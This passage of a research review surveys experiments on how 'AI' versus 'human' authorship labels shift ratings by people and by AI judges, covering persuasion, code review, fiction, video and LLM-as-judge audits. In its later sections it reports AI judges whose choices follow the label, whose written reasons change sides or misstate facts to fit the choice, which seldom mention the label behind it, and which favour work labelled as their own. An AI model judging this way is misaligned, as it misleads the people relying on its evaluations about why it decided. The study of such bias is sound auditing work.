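| Rephrasing | 49% | 65% | 32% |
| Summaries | 45% | 61% | 24% |
| Persuasion | 49% | 64% | 32% |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a preference of over 30%, which is easy to misread. In the rephrasing task, correct labels raised the human text's share from 49% to 65%, an increase of about a third but only 16 percentage points. Swapping the correct labels changed the share by 32 to 37 points, depending on the task.

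Without labels, the workers mostly couldn't tell which text a human had written. They identified it about half the time in the rephrasing and persuasion tasks and 57% of the time for summaries, which is slightly better than chance. But they made these guesses just before stating their preferences, so even the blind condition prompted them to think about authorship. In the other conditions, the two labels appeared side by side, and a worker in a hurry could have chosen by label without reading much. Haverals and Martin used the same three conditions with both human readers and AI judges.

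The result for readability is still a double standard, because readability, like clarity, depends only on what is on the page.

In a study by Nahar and colleagues, readers were more lenient toward fallacies in news comments when the comments had a human label, and they also worked faster. Participants who thought a person had written the comments, with or without help from AI, spent about 25 minutes evaluating them, while the others spent about 28. The first group may have checked the reasoning less carefully, though these totals don't show whether they spent less time on the fallacies in particular.

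Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to three AI judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same instructions about who had written them. After correction for multiple tests, no two labels produced significantly different ratings. An overall test found some variation between labels, so a small effect is possible, but there was no sign that the judges rated fallacious comments more leniently when they were labeled as human.

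Ratings that stay stable when the label changes may still distinguish good reasoning from bad only weakly. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points above those with a fallacy, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. The gap for human readers was 1.28 points when comments were labeled as AI-written and only 0.42 when they were labeled as human-written. People distinguished the two kinds of comment about as sharply as Gemini under the AI label, but less sharply than any of the three models under the human label.

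*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect in an experiment on political persuasion. Its 1,601 American participants each read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The label credited the message to "an expert AI model" or "a policy expert", both described as trained in US policy, or gave no source. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

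The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The difference in this effect between the AI label and the human label was −1.04 points (95% interval −2.89 to +0.80), which is not significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so few can have missed or doubted it.

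This is good evidence against a large penalty, but a modest one is still possible. At the lower end of the interval, the AI label would remove about 30% of the message's effect. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 3 points, and they acknowledge that smaller differences could matter in an election.

The researchers also repeated the analysis without the people who disbelieved their label. The estimate moved from −1.04 to −1.82, which was just short of statistical significance. But the exclusion removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the full-sample estimate is safer to rely on.

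Readers who know a subject well may also react differently. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with a background in machine learning rated research abstracts. Some were written by the papers' original authors, some were written by a small language model from the full paper, and the rest were edited by the model. Half the readers were told which kind they were reading, and the other half had to guess. Those who guessed were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce with three options.

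Telling readers the source didn't lower their trust in any kind of abstract. On a scale from −2 to +2, average trust in the fully AI-written abstracts was 0.51 among readers who guessed the source and 0.54 among those who were told. For the human-written abstracts, the averages were 0.38 and 0.78. Disclosure therefore raised trust in the human abstracts by about 0.4 points and hardly changed trust in the AI ones. An auditor who looked only at the AI abstracts would miss this difference, although with so few readers it could easily be chance. Because all the labels were true, the experiment also can't separate the effect of a label from the qualities of the text.

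In one experiment in *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read the same ChatGPT-written advice, attributed either to ChatGPT or to another online worker. They rated it as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when it was attributed to ChatGPT, and were less inclined to recommend following it. The other worker was anonymous, so an expert's reputation can't explain the gap.

### Code

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of Python code. They told some engineers that a colleague had written it with help from AI, and the others that a colleague had written it without AI. Engineers who believed AI had helped rated the colleague's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger when the colleague was a woman or an older worker.

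The experiment was part of a large technology company's effort to learn why so few of its engineers used its AI coding assistant. According to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), the company had already installed the assistant on every work computer and promoted it to all 28,698 of its software engineers. Fear of looking less competent is a plausible reason not to use such a tool.

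*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no penalty among reviewers who had adopted AI themselves (Cohen's d = −0.02), compared with d = −0.46 among non-adopters. But the engineers had chosen whether to adopt AI. Using it may have made them more tolerant, or people who already thought well of AI may have been more likely to adopt it.

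Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Microsoft, where almost everyone uses AI. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four code changes. The description of each change included either the line "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". The page also showed the supposed author's job title, either Level 1 Engineer (junior) or Principal Engineer (senior). Each engineer saw all four combinations of AI use and job title, randomly assigned to the four changes.

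The AI line had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. On a standardized scale of the author's competence, the estimate was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to +0.06. The penalty that Acar and colleagues found would be about −0.28 on this scale, so the interval excludes a penalty that large. Job title did affect ratings, with reviewers scoring senior authors 0.18 higher on competence and their code 0.15 higher, though the code was the same.

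The effect of the title works as a positive control, but a weaker one for the AI label than it seems, because a reviewer could notice the title and overlook the AI line. The title stayed at the top of the screen beside the author's name and photo, while the AI line was one sentence in the description below. Butler and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had noticed the AI line. At least some reviewers had, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labeled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code.

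The titles were also confounded with names, a problem familiar to résumé researchers. The two junior authors were always called Reese and Skylar, and the two senior ones Leslie and Pat. Butler and colleagues chose these names because they don't signal gender, but they may suggest different ages, so some of the penalty for junior authors could be a reaction to the names. Randomly assigning names to titles would have prevented this.

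A label can change how people review work even when their ratings stay the same. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labeled as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented AI tool. Reviewers looked longer at the labeled passages. On one complex 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

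Many of the reviewers said they were more thorough with AI code, but their eye movements didn't support this. People's eyes make shorter jumps when they read line by line, and the reviewers' jumps were about the same length with and without the label. Twelve of the 32 said they looked for different things in the AI code. Those who trusted AI tended to concentrate on style and consistency, while those who didn't trust it concentrated on logical errors.

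The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 reviewers used it, some going back and forth to check that the code matched. Some of the extra time may therefore be due to the prompt rather than AI authorship. An auditor could separate the two by presenting the same text as a colleague's request above human-labeled code. Khojah and colleagues didn't collect quality scores, so their experiment shows a change in attention but not an attribution effect.

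### Stories, poems and short videos

The most extensive evidence on creative work comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), which reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In a typical experiment, each person read one short story or poem and was told that its author was either an AI model or "a participant in a prior study", with the text the same in both cases. Across the experiments, being told that AI was involved lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

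Most of the texts came from ChatGPT, so readers might have been reacting to weaknesses in the writing that fit the label. To test this, Raj and colleagues used five prize-winning stories from a magazine's competitions. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, and a label saying that a person had written them with an AI model lowered it by the same amount.

The researchers tried many ways of changing the penalty. They varied whether a story was in the first or third person and whether its characters were humans, animals, aliens or robots. They had some people read an article about AI's emotional abilities first, and in other experiments they gave the AI a name and a gender. None of these changes had a reliable effect. Humanizing the AI made the penalty significantly larger in one experiment, but two repetitions with similar or stronger wording found no such change, so the first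 result was probably a false positive.

An earlier version of the project also gives reason for caution. In 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that an AI label had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories and a negative effect on ratings of emotional poems. They withdrew the paper in June 2024, and their later experiments found penalties for stories too.

Whether the penalty is a double standard depends on what readers rated. Five of the experiments asked separately about enjoyment, creativity and quality. In the preregistered analyses, the AI label significantly lowered enjoyment in all five but quality in only three. The effect on enjoyment is therefore better supported, though not necessarily larger, and it isn't evidence of a double standard. A lower quality rating is harder to justify, particularly for the prize-winning stories, but the researchers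 measured only the general appeal of those.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, showed 618 people in South Korea a short video of someone's hands, either writing with a fountain pen or performing a finger dance. People had made both videos. Some viewers saw the label "Creator Made" on the screen, some saw "AI Generated", and some saw no label. Viewers then rated from 1 to 7 how much time, practice and care had gone into the video.

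| Label | Average perceived effort |
|---|---|
| "Creator Made" | 4.40 |
| No label | 4.19 |
| "AI Generated" | 3.48 |

The AI label lowered perceived effort by 0.71 points compared with no label. The human label raised it by 0.21 points, which was not statistically significant. Lim and colleagues conclude that viewers assume a person made a video unless told otherwise, so the human label adds little. This is plausible, though their estimate is also compatible with an increase of up to about 0.4 points.

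Nahar and colleagues found the reverse, since their unlabeled comments scored like AI-labeled ones. People's assumptions about unlabeled work may therefore vary with the setting. In the policy experiment, 39% of the people who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

Lim and colleagues interpret perceived effort as a sign of value, but it isn't a rating of the video. If AI had generated the finger dance, nobody would have practiced it, so viewers who believed the label reasonably inferred that less effort went into it. The label also seems to have changed viewers' intentions much less than it changed perceived effort. Adding up the paths in the researchers' statistical model gives a drop of about 0.18 points in viewers' intention to like, save or search for similar videos.

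### Judging the person

Some of these experiments measured opinions of the author and others measured opinions of the work. News reports tend to describe both as "bias against AI", but they call for different standards. A program is weaker evidence of a colleague's skill if AI helped write it, because the reviewer can't tell who solved the hard parts. A reviewer could reasonably rate the colleague's competence closer to average while giving the code full marks. The 9% penalty that Acar and colleagues found is therefore not a double standard by itself. The larger penalty for women is more suspicious, because AI help should obscure a woman's skill no more than a man's.

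In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that disclosing AI use reduced others' trust in the person who disclosed it. The tasks ranged from communications and analytics to art. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and, as Butler and colleagues report, even when AI had only proofread the work. It fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

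These experiments show that disclosing AI use can damage a writer's reputation, but readers who trust the writer less may still think the report is just as good. Proofreading is the most revealing case, because a person who used AI only to find typing errors supplied all the ideas, which leaves little reason to doubt their ability. If readers trust someone less for using AI this way than for using a spelling checker, they may be applying a double standard to the person. An audit could test this by adding a label that mentions a spelling checker.

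Doctors face a similar penalty. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. Participants had no diagnosis or treatment to evaluate, so the study measured only attitudes toward the doctors. The advertisements didn't make clear what the AI was for, and a patient might feel differently about software that writes up notes than about software that chooses a drug.

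In 2025, Reif, Larrick and Soll also reported a social penalty for using AI. Their measures included how lazy or diligent people seemed, and Butler and colleagues based their questions about competence and laziness on that work. Butler and colleagues' experiment is especially useful because the same Microsoft engineers rated both the code and its author. The AI line did not affect their ratings of the author's competence or laziness, and the experiment found no AI penalty for the code either. When the author had a junior title, the engineers rated both the author and the identical code lower.

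### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in many ways at once, so a simple comparison can't show which difference matters. The table sets out the main candidates.

| Study | What raters judged | Could they check it? | AI's role in the label | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Readability, summaries, persuasion | Mostly | Wrote the text | Large penalty relative to the human label |
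| Nahar and colleagues | Logic of comments | Yes | Wrote the text | Large gap for flawed comments, none for sound ones |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy messages | Partly | Wrote the text | None detected |
| Acar and colleagues | An engineer's competence | No | Helped | 9% lower |
| Butler and colleagues | Code and its author | Partly | Helped | None detected |
| Raj and colleagues | Stories and poems | Partly a matter of taste | Wrote the text or helped | 6.2% lower on average |
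| Lim and colleagues | Effort behind a video | No | Generated the video | 0.71 points lower than with no label |

In these experiments, the kind of work explains less of the penalty for AI attribution than one might expect. To test a version of the idea that people object to AI in art but not in practical work, Raj and colleagues told some readers to judge a story's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The penalty did not differ significantly between the groups. Zhu and colleagues found almost the same preference in all three of their tasks, which included work as different as rephrasing an encyclopedia entry and arguing for a policy.

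The outcome being measured may matter more. Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in support for a policy, and someone can find a writer unimpressive and still accept the argument. The researchers cite earlier work showing that people's ratings of political messages don't reliably predict how persuasive the messages are. This can't be the whole explanation, because the labels also didn't change how accurate people thought the messages were.

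Labels that give AI a larger role may cause a larger penalty. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a detailed statement about AI's part in writing a news story lowered readers' trust and their willingness to subscribe, while a one-line disclosure gave results similar to no disclosure. Altay and Gilardi found no detectable penalty when they defined "AI-generated" to mean that AI had only improved a journalist's style.

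Other experiments don't fit this explanation. Readers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment treated a person with AI assistance like a person working alone, while those in Raj and colleagues' experiment treated a writer with AI assistance like an AI. Perhaps people mainly care who supplied the ideas when they judge an argument, but want the whole work to be human when they read fiction. Nobody has tested that by putting the same labels on both kinds of text. The policy experiment is also hard to compare with the others because its AI label, though strong, called the model an expert, which may have canceled a penalty that a plain "Written by an AI" would have produced.

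**Raters' own use of AI** is the explanation with the best support in studies of code. The penalty was close to zero among engineers who had adopted AI, and Butler and colleagues found none at a company where 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. In the experiment with research abstracts, all the readers had used language models, and knowing that AI had written an abstract didn't reduce their trust in it.

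General familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reliably reduce the penalty. Raj and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the penalty and people's familiarity with AI tools, and Gallegos and colleagues found that prior experience with AI made no significant difference. In Schilke and Reimann's combined analysis of their experiments, people with favorable attitudes to technology still showed a penalty, but a smaller one. The findings on age conflict. Older people judged the AI label more harshly in the policy experiment, while younger people judged doctors who used AI more harshly.

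These findings could fit together if raters penalize AI-attributed work less when they use AI for the same task themselves. An engineer who uses a coding assistant every day knows that a competent colleague might too, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has no comparable reason to respect an AI-written poem. But the evidence compares people who had chosen whether to use AI, in different companies and with different labels. The Microsoft engineers might also have shown no penalty because they overlooked the line about AI.

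**Whether raters can check the quality.** Readers of the news comments had everything they needed to spot a fallacy, yet their ratings showed one of the largest gaps. Zhu and colleagues' workers followed the labels even with the full news article beside the two summaries. Readers of the policy messages had much less opportunity to check the facts, and their ratings hardly moved. These results don't fit the idea that labels stand in for missing information, because labels should then matter most when the work is hard to check.

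However, people who can check the work may not do so. In the experiment with news comments, people spent less time on the task when they thought a person had supplied the ideas, and they gave higher ratings to bad arguments. The software reviewers looked longer at code when they thought AI had written it. Both results suggest that a label can change how much attention people give the work before it changes any score. This difference in attention would also explain why sound comments showed no gap, since readers can give a sound argument a good rating whether they check it closely or skim it.

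## What audits of AI judges have found

AI judges can be more sensitive to labels than people are. In one experiment, swapping the human and AI labels on two texts changed which text the judges preferred in at least a third of comparisons. But several audits in which judges scored one text at a time found effects close to zero.

### Thirty versions of a bus ride

Haverals and Martin ran that experiment, giving people and AI judges the same task. They chose 30 pieces from Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 then rewrote a plain version of the story in each of the 30 styles, such as a sonnet, a dream or Cockney slang.

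For each style, evaluators chose whether Queneau's version, in English translation, or GPT-4's matched it better. The 556 people judged five pairs each, with either no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Thirteen AI models judged every pair three times under each of these conditions. The last three rows of the table come from follow-up experiments.

| Evaluators and labels | AI text chosen, no labels | AI text chosen, correct labels | AI text chosen, swapped labels | Swing in points |
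|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, labels naming Queneau and GPT-4 | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| AI judges, labels naming Queneau and GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| AI judges, "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
| AI judges, "a human" and "an award-winning AI" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |
| 14 AI judges, texts by all 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

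In the main experiment, correct labels lowered the AI judges' preference for GPT-4's version by 19.6 points, and swapped labels raised it by 14.7. For people, the changes were 7.5 and 6.2 points. All 13 models had a larger swing than the human average.

The published confidence intervals treat the models' 3,488 choices as independent, although they come from 13 models and 30 pairs of texts. Treating the 30 styles as the independent units raises the standard error of the 34.3-point swing from 1.9 points to about 3.4, but the effect is still far too large to be due to chance.

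To check whether some peculiarity of GPT-4's writing had made the labels matter more, Haverals and Martin had 14 models, the original 13 and GPT-4, each write all 30 pieces and judge one another's work against Queneau's. The swing averaged 25.8 points, but was 54.8 for the most label-sensitive judge, Command R. It ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points across individual pairings of judge and writer. Each pairing covers only 30 pieces, so some of that spread is due to chance.

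These judges changed their choice in 32.5% of comparisons when the labels were swapped. Combined with the 25.8-point swing, this implies that they chose whichever work was labeled human in about 29% of comparisons and whichever was labeled AI in about 3%.

Marioriyad and colleagues found swings in the same direction when six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. On the factual answers, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3 and Qwen3 had swings of 6 or 7 points. On the stories, their swings were 16, 7, 11 and 25 points, and Gemma 3's was 45.

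Marioriyad and colleagues describe the measure behind these figures in two ways. They define it in the text as the share of choices that change when the labels are swapped. Their tables instead report a net shift, which is how much more often the first response wins under one arrangement of the labels than under the other. In the earlier example of 200 pairs, the first definition would give 28% and the second 12 points. Some tables contain negative values, which a share can't be, so the figures must be net shifts and are comparable with the swings in the Queneau experiment.

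Marioriyad and colleagues also describe an order of preference, with experts first, followed by humans, language models and unknown sources. The top and bottom of that order are weakly supported. The expert result comes only from GPT-4o on factual answers. Its choices swung 18 points when the labels were "expert" and "unknown", compared with 7 for "human" and "unknown". The preference for language models over unknown sources was 2 to 4 points in the two models with a reported comparison, a net change of two to four choices in 100 pairs.

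### What the famous name added

When Haverals and Martin replaced the names with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", the models' swing fell from 34 points to 23. They describe the two effects as comparable in size, but the drop suggests that about a third of the original swing came from the names and wording. The remaining 23 points are better evidence of a general preference for human work. Calling the AI "award-winning" made little further difference.

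People never saw the neutral labels, so the finding that AI judges were 2.5 times as biased as people applies only to labels that named Queneau and GPT-4. The ratio for neutral labels could be larger or smaller.

Recognizing the book could also have affected the results. Among the human participants, 8% had read it and another 23% had heard of it. The swing among those who didn't know it was 13.4 points, almost the same as among all participants, so familiarity doesn't explain the human result.

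The models probably encountered the book in training, and their instructions named Queneau even in the blind condition, so a model could have guessed which version was his before it saw any label. Such guessing would tend to weaken the effect of the swapped labels and make the swing smaller, so it is unlikely to explain the models' greater bias. But this possibility makes the blind condition a less reliable baseline for splitting the swing in two.

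The models tested are also old now. Haverals and Martin ran the main experiment between April and June 2025, with judges ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed the largest effect, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### A forbidden letter

One of the 30 styles is the lipogram, which avoids a certain letter, in this case "e". The translation of Queneau's version follows the rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Anyone can check this by counting letters, and the count doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

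The AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 judgments when its label was correct and in 23 of 36 when the label credited it to Queneau. Some of the judges that chose it praised it for leaving out the letter "e". This is a clear double standard unless the human label is evidence of something else that makes a lipogram good.

People moved the other way, choosing the rule-breaking version in 12 of 31 judgments with correct labels and 6 of 33 with swapped ones. Haverals and Martin conclude that people kept to the rule whatever the label. That conclusion is too generous, because nearly half of the people who saw no labels chose the version that broke the rule. The difference between the two labeled groups is also small enough to be due to chance.

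### Reasons that change sides

The AI judges had to explain their choices. In the science fiction pair, Queneau's version has invented words such as "astrohelicoptering", while GPT-4's moves the bus ride to a space station. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Queneau's version when the labels were correct, and cited the invented words as a strength. With the labels swapped, it chose the one GPT-4 wrote and called the same words excessive and distracting.

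To find out how common this was, Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations from the experiment with 14 models. In each pair, the same judge discussed the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. Three language models, which weren't told about the labels, recorded which of six criteria each explanation used and which text it favored on each criterion.

| Criterion | How often it switched to favoring the other text |
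|---|---|
| Vocabulary and sound | 31% |
| Obeying a formal rule | 30% |
| Fit with the genre | 29% |
| Natural voice | 25% |
| Novelty | 13% |
| Clarity | 9% |

These percentages cover only pairs in which both explanations used the criterion. For every criterion, at least 85% of the switches favored whichever text was labeled human.

The judges were selective about when they brought up clarity, so the low figure for it doesn't show that they treated it fairly. In 43% of the pairs where at least one explanation discussed clarity, the judges mentioned it only when the labels were swapped, and in 15% only when the labels were correct. Queneau's versions are often harder to follow, and the judges seem to have treated this as a fault mainly when his text had an AI label.

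A judge that applies a criterion selectively can also apply it wrongly. Comparing two haiku with correct labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred Queneau's for its imagery and didn't mention syllables. With the labels swapped, it preferred the AI's poem and praised it for keeping closer to the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. This praise was mistaken, because the AI's poem has four lines and doesn't follow that pattern, while Queneau's translated haiku does.

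The switched criteria are not separate evidence of bias, because the judges chose first and explained afterward, so they needed a new explanation whenever their choice changed. At least one criterion switched in 96% of the pairs in which the choice changed and in about 1% of the others. The explanations do show that a choice influenced by a label can come with a sensible-sounding literary argument.

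### Labels the judges don't mention

Judges' explanations rarely mention the label, so someone who relied on them to find bias would miss it. In experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, Gemma 3 had a 45-point swing on stories but mentioned the source in only 1.5% of its explanations.

The judges sometimes mentioned the labels in their explanations. When the labels were "educated" and "uneducated", Qwen3 referred to the author's education in 76% of its explanations for factual answers, and Gemma 3 did so in 58%. On stories, Qwen3 mentioned education in only 13% of its explanations, although its swing between those two labels was 74 points.

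A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its choices. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, Qwen3 mentioned it in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, but the net shift in its choices was only 3 points. Searching the explanations for mentions of labels would therefore have flagged ethnicity and missed the larger effect of AI authorship.

### One statement at a time

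*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports much smaller effects in an audit of opinions. Four models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, together wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100%, once without a source and once under each of nine source labels, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

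When no source was given, average agreement with the statements was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer, even though the models come from companies in three countries and commentators often describe them as politically opposed.

Compared with no label, the label "an LLM" lowered agreement on a 100-point scale by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok, and raised it by 0.60 for o3-mini. The attribution effect, which is the difference between the AI and human labels, was even smaller because the label "a person" moved each model's ratings in the same direction. For o3-mini, "a person" raised agreement by 0.67 points, only 0.07 more than "an LLM" did.

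The label "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.18 points across all topics, more than ten times as much as "an LLM" did. On international politics, the China label lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 24.43 points and Grok's by 14.22.

Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias but doubt that it is simple hostility. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favor of universal public healthcare likewise fell from 95% to 0% when the supposed author was American. In both cases, the model seems to have rated how well the statement fitted its supposed author rather than whether it was reasonable.

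This is a failure of information equivalence, since the label changed what the judge thought it was rating. The words "an LLM" don't suggest any particular view on Taiwan or healthcare, which may be why they had so little effect. The result is therefore good evidence that an AI label hardly changes how much a judge agrees with an opinion, but weak evidence about whether it changes quality scores.

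Another audit that used single scores also found a small effect. According to Leysen and colleagues, Cheong and colleagues reported in 2025 that human readers and two language models rated a news article slightly lower when a line disclosed help from AI tools. But single scores don't always produce a small effect, since all of Leysen and colleagues' AI reviewers gave lower ratings to papers that claimed an AI had done everything.

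### Which AI the label names

"AI" can mean the judge itself, a rival or a particular product, and judges treat these differently. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. The three models then voted for the best post on each topic and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts without labels, with correct labels and with two arrangements of false labels.

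Posts tended to do better when labeled "Claude" and worse when labeled "Gemini", regardless of who had written them. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes when they were correctly labeled, but only 18% when they were labeled "Gemini". Gemini also gave its own posts a smaller share of its votes when they carried its name, 11% with correct labels compared with 45% without labels.

An AI label can therefore be an advantage. If the auditor in the running example had used the label "Written by Claude" instead of "Written by an AI", these judges might have shown a bonus rather than a penalty. The posts covered only ten topics, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

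Chae and colleagues used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" to compare how judges score their own work and others' without the influence of any model's reputation. The ten judges were recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and the judges scored these sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

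Chae and colleagues matched sets that each judge had picked with sets by other models that the judge had given about the same score without labels. The judge then scored both sets under each label.

| Who picked the ingredients | Average under "your own" | Average under "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.43 points, and the true source made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labeled "your own", so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual models.

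Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores to work labeled "your own" and lower scores to work labeled "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels. It may have been reacting to the presence of any label, which a placebo label would have shown.

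Chae and colleagues didn't include a human label, so their experiment doesn't measure whether judges score work differently when it's attributed to an AI rather than a person. Eight of the ten judges scored work attributed to "another language model" lower than unlabeled work, but they might also have scored work attributed to "another person" lower.

The label's effect also depended on the criterion. In a second experiment, the ten models judged research proposals on scales from 1 to 10. Labeling proposals as the judge's own work raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Averaging all the criteria would have hidden the drop in feasibility.

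Germani and Spitale, by contrast, found that three of their four models agreed less with statements when told they had written them. DeepSeek, for example, rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 50% when no source was given and at 0% when told it had written the statement, on the grounds that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. A judge may thus rate work higher in quality when told the work is its own, but still reject a supposed opinion of its own that it isn't meant to hold.

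### Preferring AI text without knowing it

AI judges can also prefer AI-written text when nobody tells them who wrote it. This preference is separate from any bias about the AI label, and the two can point in opposite directions. In the 14-model experiment by Haverals and Martin, judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, but only 39.9% of the time with correct ones.

Leysen and colleagues cite two reported preferences that removing the labels wouldn't eliminate. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models prefer descriptions written by language models to other descriptions of the same items. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that AI judges favor their own outputs, a tendency researchers call self-preference.

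Researchers disagree about the cause of self-preference, and Chae and colleagues describe two explanations. Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. Wataoka and colleagues argued that judges favor familiar text, meaning text whose words they could easily have predicted.

A third possibility is that much of the preference reflects quality rather than bias. A strong model writes good answers, so it will score them highly even if it judges fairly. In Chae and colleagues' blind experiment, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above those of other models, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so the raw gap can be a misleading measure of favoritism. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points below the others.

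Once the analysis allowed for such differences in quality, no reliable self-preference remained. This result counts against the familiarity explanation, because each model had characteristic tastes. About half the time, a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection, five times the rate expected by chance. The result is weaker evidence against self-recognition, because a list of ready-made ingredients contains none of the model's own prose and may have given the judge too little to recognize.

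Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to the difficulty of telling which of two responses is better. Self-preference may therefore be much smaller than early studies suggested, at least when judges see no labels.

### Close contests

Audits disagree partly because some ask judges to pick a winner and others ask them to give a score. Saraf and colleagues used both methods with the same judges and posts. Labels changed votes by up to 50 percentage points, but quality ratings by no more than 12 points out of 100.

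This doesn't necessarily mean that judges are fairer when they give scores. Suppose the AI label lowers every score by 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, the two texts in a pair are equally good on average, and a judge's view of the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The AI text will then win 34.5% of comparisons with correct labels and 65.5% with swapped ones, a swing of 31 percentage points, which is nearly as large as in the main Queneau experiment. But the audit of 200 answers in the running example could reliably detect only effects of 0.24 points or more, so it might well miss the same bias.

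The Queneau results support this explanation. In 12 of the 30 styles, the unlabeled comparisons were fairly close, with the AI judges choosing GPT-4's version between 30% and 70% of the time, and the swing averaged 48 points. In another 12 styles, one version won more than 80% of the unlabeled comparisons, and the swing averaged 16 points. In the "Hesitation" style, the judges never chose GPT-4's version without labels, and swapping the labels made almost no difference.

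A large swing therefore partly reflects the texts being judged. How large a bias must be to matter depends on how people use the judge. A small bias can change the order when a developer ranks similar models by counting wins, because those contests are close, but a teacher who wants a score out of 7 may never notice it.

The kind of work could matter too. In the study by Marioriyad and colleagues, all four models with reported results for both tasks had a larger swing on stories than on factual answers, although the difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash was a single point. This may be because stories leave more room for taste, but the pairs of stories may also have been closer in quality than the pairs of answers. The lipogram result also shows that a label can matter even when the criterion is a rule.

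### Older judges and newer ones

Many of the large effects come from models that are now outdated, while Nahar and colleagues found no significant effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may suggest that newer judges no longer have the bias.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different results in two studies. In the Queneau experiment it preferred texts with a human label, as all 13 judges did. When Nahar and colleagues asked it to rate the logic of comments one at a time, the labels made no significant difference. A change of model can't explain the contrast, but the task, wording and scoring method also differed, and any of them could.

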